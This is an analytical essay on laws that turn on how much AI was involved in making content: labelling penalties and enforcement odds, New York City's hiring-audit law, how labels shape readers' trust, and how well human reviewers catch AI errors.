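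American fines are much smaller, and even Oregon's fine for an unlabelled election ad can't exceed $10,000. The harshest sanctions for individuals aren't fines. A student can lose her degree because a chatbot wrote too much of her thesis, whereas a newspaper that failed to label an article would owe $1,000 for a first offence under New York's bill. An author who loses her copyright registration may lose a great deal if the book is a bestseller, but almost nothing if nobody wants to copy it.

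The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose New York's bill is in force and a newspaper publishes 100 AI-written articles without the required labels. The attorney general has a 1% chance of catching each article, independently of the others. A judge counts each article caught as a separate offence and imposes the full penalty of $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each one after that.

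On average, the attorney general catches one article. If every offence cost $5,000, the expected cost would be $5,000. But the first offence costs $4,000 less, and there is a 63% chance that the newspaper commits at least one offence that the attorney general catches:

(100 × 0.01 × $5,000) − (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) × $4,000 ≈ $2,460

The expected cost is about $25 per article, before legal fees and any damage to the newspaper's reputation. If the attorney general had a 10% chance of catching each article, it would rise to about $46,000.

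The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a subpoena about one article could expose the other 99. A 1% chance of an investigation that finds all 100, with penalties totalling $496,000, would make the expected cost $4,960. How a judge counts offences matters even more, because treating all 100 articles as a single first offence would reduce the expected cost to $10. The judge could also impose no penalty, since under the New York State Senate's text a court "may" impose one but doesn't have to.

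The attorney general could cheaply improve the chance of finding violations by running a newspaper's website through an AI-text detector. Detectors are best at recognising text written entirely by AI, which is also the text most likely to need a label under the bill. Investigators could use a flag to decide whose records to request, but not as proof, which would reduce the harm from false positives.

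### What disclosure costs

A publisher or student deciding whether to disclose AI use will also consider how other people might react. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona compared trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI with trust in those that did not. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

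Trust still fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output. Schilke and Reimann report in *The transparency dilemma* that it also fell when disclosure was mandatory, so a legal duty to disclose would not necessarily protect people who comply. They attribute the effect to a belief that using AI is a less legitimate way to do the job. The drop in trust was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but it still occurred.

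People also seem to believe news less when it comes from generative AI. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a 2022 paper, based on two experiments, titled "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less".

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. The risk of exposure therefore gives people a reason to disclose, but only if it is high enough. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of her clients' trust by disclosing and, as an illustrative figure, 40% if a client found out. She would lose more trust on average by staying silent only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. If that chance were 1%, staying silent would lose her an average of 0.4%.

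Ratings in an experiment don't show how many clients would leave the designer, and a newspaper's readers might barely notice a small label. The penalty for disclosure may also shrink as people get used to AI, though the University of Arizona says the researchers don't know whether it will. But even a small loss could outweigh an expected fine of $25 per article. Such a loss would also help explain why so few researchers and newspapers disclose their use of AI.

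An EU newspaper doesn't have to label an article that an editor has properly reviewed, so any distrust the label would cause gives the newspaper a reason to carry out that review. It also gives the newspaper more reason to falsely claim that an editor reviewed the article, so the incentive improves articles only if authorities sometimes ask for evidence of the review.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

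New York City has enforced a threshold of AI involvement since July 2023 through Local Law 144, which covers some automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences in results by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

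New York City's AI hiring law applies only if an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city defined "substantially" for this purpose, unlike the drafters of New York State's news bill. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors supported.

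Suppose two banks buy the same software to score job applicants. Both give the score 40% of the weight in their decisions, but the first gives the interview 35% and work experience 25%, while the second gives the interview 45% and work experience 15%. Only the first bank needs an audit, as long as the second never lets the score overrule its other evidence. Applicants can't see this difference in weights. Many recruiters don't use explicit weights, and someone who glances at a score and a CV may not know which influenced her more.

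#### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required audits and notices as jobseekers might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings in October and November 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

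These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, while the students never applied. An employer could also have decided that its software didn't have enough influence to qualify. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

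Many employers seem to have decided that the law did not cover them. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it did not apply. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law's definition. Others told candidates that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion.

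The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly for *Auditing the Audits* and also found few audits. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 by November 2024, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the old one could no longer compare them.

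#### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had no effective enforcement system.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper reports that 75% of auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to send her complaint to the employer it was about. Even a working helpline would have had limited use, because a candidate who never received a notice may not know that software scored her application and so has no reason to call.

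The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and where the company had posted the results. Technical help was available from another city agency, but the department mostly did not use it.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department was therefore checking only employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, so it could not find any that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

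The 17 potential violations reflect weak enforcement more than a bad threshold, because officials could have found them by reading the published documents carefully. The threshold better explains the missing audits. To challenge an employer that claims an exemption, officials would need to find out how its recruiters use the software, perhaps by interviewing them or watching a demonstration.

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Its position is hard to defend, because an agency that relies on complaints will see little evidence of violations that candidates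 can't detect.

*Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, while Timko and Schmidt say that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, can issue subpoenas and has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The record up to June 2025 may therefore understate what the law can achieve with a more active agency.

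Other states have chosen different thresholds. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify employees whenever they use AI for certain employment purposes, though officials have postponed the detailed rules (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Employers there can't avoid the notice by giving the interview slightly more weight. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers there may again be able to argue that their software had too little influence.

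### Enforcement without prosecutions

A rule can still work when prosecutions are rare. Many professionals follow rules because their colleagues expect it or a contract requires it, and others because someone they harm could sue. Local Law 144 offers some support for this, since employers and software vendors published 116 audits even though enforcement was rare. One employer in the student study said it used automated tools elsewhere but had avoided using them for jobs in New York City.

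Professional norms have done less to make people disclose AI use, and disclosure remains rare in both research papers and newspapers. Many authors who don't disclose may have broken no rule, but their silence gives little reason to expect norms alone to bring about disclosure. Norms work best when colleagues can see who ignores them, but a journal editor can rarely tell from a manuscript how its author wrote it.

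Contracts are more promising when the other party can see the work in progress. Journalists are likely to notice if their newspaper starts publishing chatbot drafts, and their union can file a grievance if the contract forbids it. A publisher could require a novelist to keep her drafts and chatbot conversations and hand them over in a dispute. There is little evidence for this, however, because nobody appears to have counted how often newsrooms or authors break such contracts.

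Liability after harm works well when the injured person knows what happened and has a reason to sue. A candidate knows that she never spoke the words in a fake recording. A company sued for copying a novel has a strong reason to investigate whether a chatbot wrote it, and can demand the author's records through the court. Liability can also apply regardless of how much AI was involved. In 2023 an employer settled a federal age discrimination case over software that had automatically rejected older applicants, and the discrimination would have been just as unlawful if a manager had rejected them.

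Suing over a missing label is much harder. A reader who doesn't know that AI wrote an article has no reason to complain, and if the article is accurate she has probably suffered no loss that a court would compensate.

Liability can even discourage disclosure. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results but doesn't require those results to meet any standard. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a tool deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Publishing a ratio below 80% could therefore help a rejected applicant sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found were below 80%. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

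The low number of bad results is what one would expect if employers hid others, though it doesn't prove that they did. Legislators could reduce the temptation to hide bad results by barring the use of published audits against employers in court, but applicants whom a tool had treated unfairly would then lose some of their best evidence.

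## Do the definitions hold as models improve?

A rule on AI involvement can come to cover more or less work without any change in its wording. Models increasingly do tasks that people used to do, and software companies build models into word processors, cameras and email programs, so people use AI without deciding to. How much this matters depends on the kind of test the rule uses.

### Share tests

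Rules that apply to anything made "in whole or in part" with AI cover more material every year. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that by August 2026, AI had written or revised text on about 24% of crawlable web pages. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages and corrects for detector errors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. At that rate, it would pass 50% around the end of 2029.

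*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It counted pages that one detector flagged and did not correct for AI text the detector missed. The sample also included many old pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third, the more relevant figure for a labelling law that applies to new work. Both studies probably miss many pages where AI only fixed the punctuation, though "in part" covers those too.

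A label on so much material would be a poor warning. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that 41% of the articles its detector classified as AI-generated contained invented claims, compared with about 5% of those it classified as human-written. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles with these rates of invented claims. AI writes ten, corrects the grammar of 80 without adding false claims, and has no part in the last ten. If only the ten AI-written articles carry a label, about four in ten labelled articles contain invented claims. If all 90 carry one, the proportion falls to 9%, not far above the 5% for unlabelled articles.

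### What people infer from a missing label

Labels also affect how people judge unlabeled material. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts each. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw an "AI-Generated" label on the AI pictures, but for some participants the researchers deliberately put a few labels on the wrong posts.

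Participants who saw labels were less likely than the control group to believe claims next to AI pictures, whether the claims were true or false. They were also more likely to believe false claims next to human-made pictures. Their score for telling true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 means guessing. They seem to have taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, though it described only the picture.

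The effect was small, and an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi with labelled headlines found no such spillover, so the evidence is stronger for pictures than for text. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other research in which labels made people more likely to believe unlabelled, misleading AI content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar effect with fact-checking warnings. When only some posts carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after researchers have explained the labelling policy to them.

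Readers' inferences are harder to predict if nearly everything has a label. In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues told people that AI had written certain Airbnb profiles that humans had actually written. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If almost every article carried an AI label, readers might therefore stop distrusting labelled articles. The few unlabelled ones could gain credibility, including those whose publishers had ignored the rule.

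### Function tests

Lists of exempt uses are written as if people ask AI for one task at a time. A writer can now ask an assistant to get her article ready to publish, and it may correct her grammar, cut a paragraph and add a statistic in one pass. Many rules exempt correcting grammar, but few would exempt adding a statistic. She may not know that the assistant added one unless she compares the edited version with her draft.

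Drafting with AI can pass for editing. In October 2025 Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer* in Ohio, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then check the facts. He filled the job in January, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Whether the chatbot is drafting or editing depends on how finished the reporter's material is, which no list of tasks can specify.

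A more durable rule would depend on whether the tool changed what the text claims. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recommends treating prompts that add content separately from those that only restyle it, because unverified additions can make a post seem more credible. The rule would also have to cover deletions, which can mislead just as badly. It would still work after a software company renamed or combined its features, but anyone applying it would need the text from before and after the edit.

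Lists can also change faster than the tools they describe. The European Commission moved translation from marked to unmarked between May and July 2026, though translation software had hardly changed.

### Control tests

Better models can make more users authors by giving them more control over the output. An illustrator who can turn a figure's head, move a lamp and redraw one sleeve determines more of a picture than someone who types a single prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office allowed for this possibility when it limited its view of prompts to current technology.

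The same progress also lets people leave more of the work to the software. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps with little supervision. A novelist could ask one for a thriller set in Lisbon and return hours later to 300 pages, having determined almost none of the expression in them. With a weaker model, she would have had to write more of the book herself.

People still intervene fairly often in the work of today's agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. These interventions are little evidence of human authorship, because an agent can write a whole chapter in one step and the person may only approve it.

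The control test can stay as it is, but rulings on particular tools will become outdated. Jason Allen made his prize-winning picture with the 2022 version of Midjourney, so a decision in his case will concern software that is already more than four years old. Later courts will find the decision more useful if the judge explains which features of the picture Allen determined, rather than relying on how Midjourney handled prompts at the time.

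### How well people catch AI errors

Review tests assume that someone who checks AI output will notice its errors. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy. California's law on clinic messages would let a clinic send replies like these without an AI notice, because a doctor had reviewed them.

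Training does not prevent such mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using and questioning AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three patients. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The gap was probably wider on the three affected patients, since the scores cover all six. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

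Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In an older mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, such suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80% to 20% and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

Showing a doctor the sources behind a recommendation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though the sources are meant to help her review it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its citations. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

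The citations mattered most when the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases when at least one did. This suggests that software could display its sources, as American device law encourages, and still lead doctors into mistakes they would not have made alone. The study does not prove that the citations changed their minds, because the numbers are small and the doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the AI's answer.

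Other experiments found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after using AI in 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the model was wrong in only 120 of them, so the pathologists had few errors to copy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and a wrong judgement for a correct suggestion in 29.

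Review works much better when the reviewer knows what the text should say. Review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. A doctor who dictated a note can remember what she said. Similarly, a reporter who attended a council meeting can check an AI-written account of it better than an editor who wasn't there.

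Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. Checking for them with a second AI system only partly solves this. The best method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) caught little more than a third of the clinical notes that left out an important fact.

There is less evidence about journalists. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes two professionals who used AI to turn articles into short news videos. AI had introduced four of the six major errors in their work, and they caught none of the four before filming. One script included the meaningless phrase "training railings". The journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The invented claims in American newspapers suggest a similar problem, though nobody knows how many of those articles an editor had checked.

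Newsrooms also disagree about how many errors are acceptable. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) examined four Norwegian newsrooms, all of which require a person to approve AI-generated content. Managers at *Dagbladet* and *VG* said their organisations needed to tolerate more AI errors, while the manager at TV2 objected to having two or three in every story. A rule based only on whether someone approved the text would treat these newsrooms alike.

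### When the model is better than its reviewer

As models improve, reviewers see fewer errors and become more likely to miss those that remain. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the items they were looking for when those items made up only 10% of the total.

They also have less reason to look carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a model that makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who catches it with probability q(e), which depends on her effort e. The probability that the final output is correct is:

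1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose extra effort raises a reviewer's chance of catching an error from 20% to 70%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the extra effort improves the accuracy of the output by five percentage points. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the gain is half a point. An employer who pays her only for accurate output would then have to offer ten times the bonus to make the same effort worthwhile.

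Reviewers may lose skill as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how people learn from handling an AI system's failures, which are rare when the system is reliable. On its assumptions, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from AI to keep their unaided ability, and would lose most of the time the software saves.

Once a model makes few enough mistakes, human review can make its output worse. Suppose an editor catches a third of the faulty drafts, about the same share as the doctors in Biro's experiment, and introduces a mistake into 1% of the sound ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 drafts as the model improves.

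| Faulty drafts from the model | Drafts she corrects | Sound drafts she spoils | Faulty articles published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | 8 | 141 |
| 50 | 17 | 10 | 43 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 17 |

Her review does more harm than good once the model's error rate falls below about 3%. Clinical trials have not shown that doctors reach this point, but they give some reason to expect it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

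Better models don't necessarily reduce the total number of harmful errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Review as a way to assign responsibility

Review may be worth requiring even if it catches few errors, because it identifies someone who must answer for the result. Nobody can sue or discipline a language model. An editor who puts her name to an article has a reason to take care, and a person the article harms knows whom to approach. *Don't blame me* (2026) treats human responsibility as a central reason for having people oversee AI in high-risk decisions.

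But a reviewer can be blamed for a mistake they had little power to prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an employee who reviews 300 AI proposals a day, and applies Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to people in that position. It also reports that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work.

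The argument from responsibility therefore supports making the newspaper or clinic liable, which chooses the software and decides how many items each employee must check. The law can do that whether or not anyone read the text. EU law already makes editorial responsibility a separate condition of its labelling exemption. The other condition, that someone reviewed the article, makes sense mainly if review improves it.

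Regulators could test whether human review catches errors by having newsrooms plant known errors in some drafts, record how many their editors catch, and remove the rest before publication. A required minimum score on this test would mean the same thing after the next model appeared, but testing would take time that small newsrooms might struggle to spare.

### Effect tests

Effect tests depend least on technology because they are based on what an audience would believe, whichever model produced the content, but audiences change. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a dip in the stock market. People who have since seen many such fakes may doubt any dramatic photograph without a source. If most voters came to distrust recordings, a campaign could argue that no reasonable person would take its cloned voice for the real one. The duty to add a disclaimer would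 then apply less often, even though some listeners would still be deceived. The EU's rule is less exposed to this problem because it takes account of vulnerable people in the foreseeable audience.

In the United States, courts are the main threat to effect tests. Judges struck down harm-based election laws in California and Hawaii. A test of whether a recording looks authentic should be easier to defend than those laws, but it still regulates speech by its content.

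A label about harm may still be more useful to the public. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises research in which labels stating only that AI had made a post had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, while labels warning that the post might mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A legislature that required such warnings would be forcing speakers to criticise their own message, which American courts would probably find harder to accept than requiring them to state that they used AI.

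### Remedies for definitions that age

Legislators could require officials to revise a definition on fixed dates, perhaps every two years. Officials would have to compare it with current tools even if nobody had complained or sued. The FDA, which had no such deadline, took more than three years to relax its reading of "recommendation". Revisions burden people who have already complied. A company may have to rebuild its marking system, and a student may begin a thesis under one rule and submit it under another. Applying the rule in force when the work began would protect the student, but universities would have to administer several versions at once.

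Official lists of examples are quicker to update than statutes, and a small newsroom can use them without a lawyer. But a company can give a new feature an exempt name, such as "polish", whatever the feature does to the text. Lists would last longer if officials gave a reason for each entry. If officials explain that blurred faces need no mark because viewers can see the blur, a company can apply the same reasoning to a tool that audibly disguises a witness's voice.

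Some rules could apply regardless of how the content was made. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that AI labels reduce complex creative work to a misleading yes or no and don't show whether the content is true. A ban on impersonating a candidate could cover a cloned voice, a human mimic and a spliced tape, so no one would have to measure AI's part. It could also cover deceptive human-made material, which participants in the labelling experiment believed more readily when AI pictures had labels. But a rule that covers more speech is harder to defend under the First Amendment. This approach also doesn't work for copyright or university degrees, where the rule exists to find out what a person contributed.

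The last remedy is to certify human work instead of labelling AI work. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos whose metadata confirms it, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring more ways to certify authentic content. As AI use spreads, marking the few things people made without it would give readers more information than labelling everything else. People who want the mark would also have a reason to supply the evidence, so the authorities would not have to search for violations.

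The burden would fall on people who had not used AI. A writer might have to record her drafts and working hours to prove that she had not used it, and readers might suspect honest work that lacked the mark. A genuine photograph could carry the mark above a false caption. Certifiers would also need their own involvement threshold to decide, for example, whether a writer who used a spelling checker could still call her article human-made.
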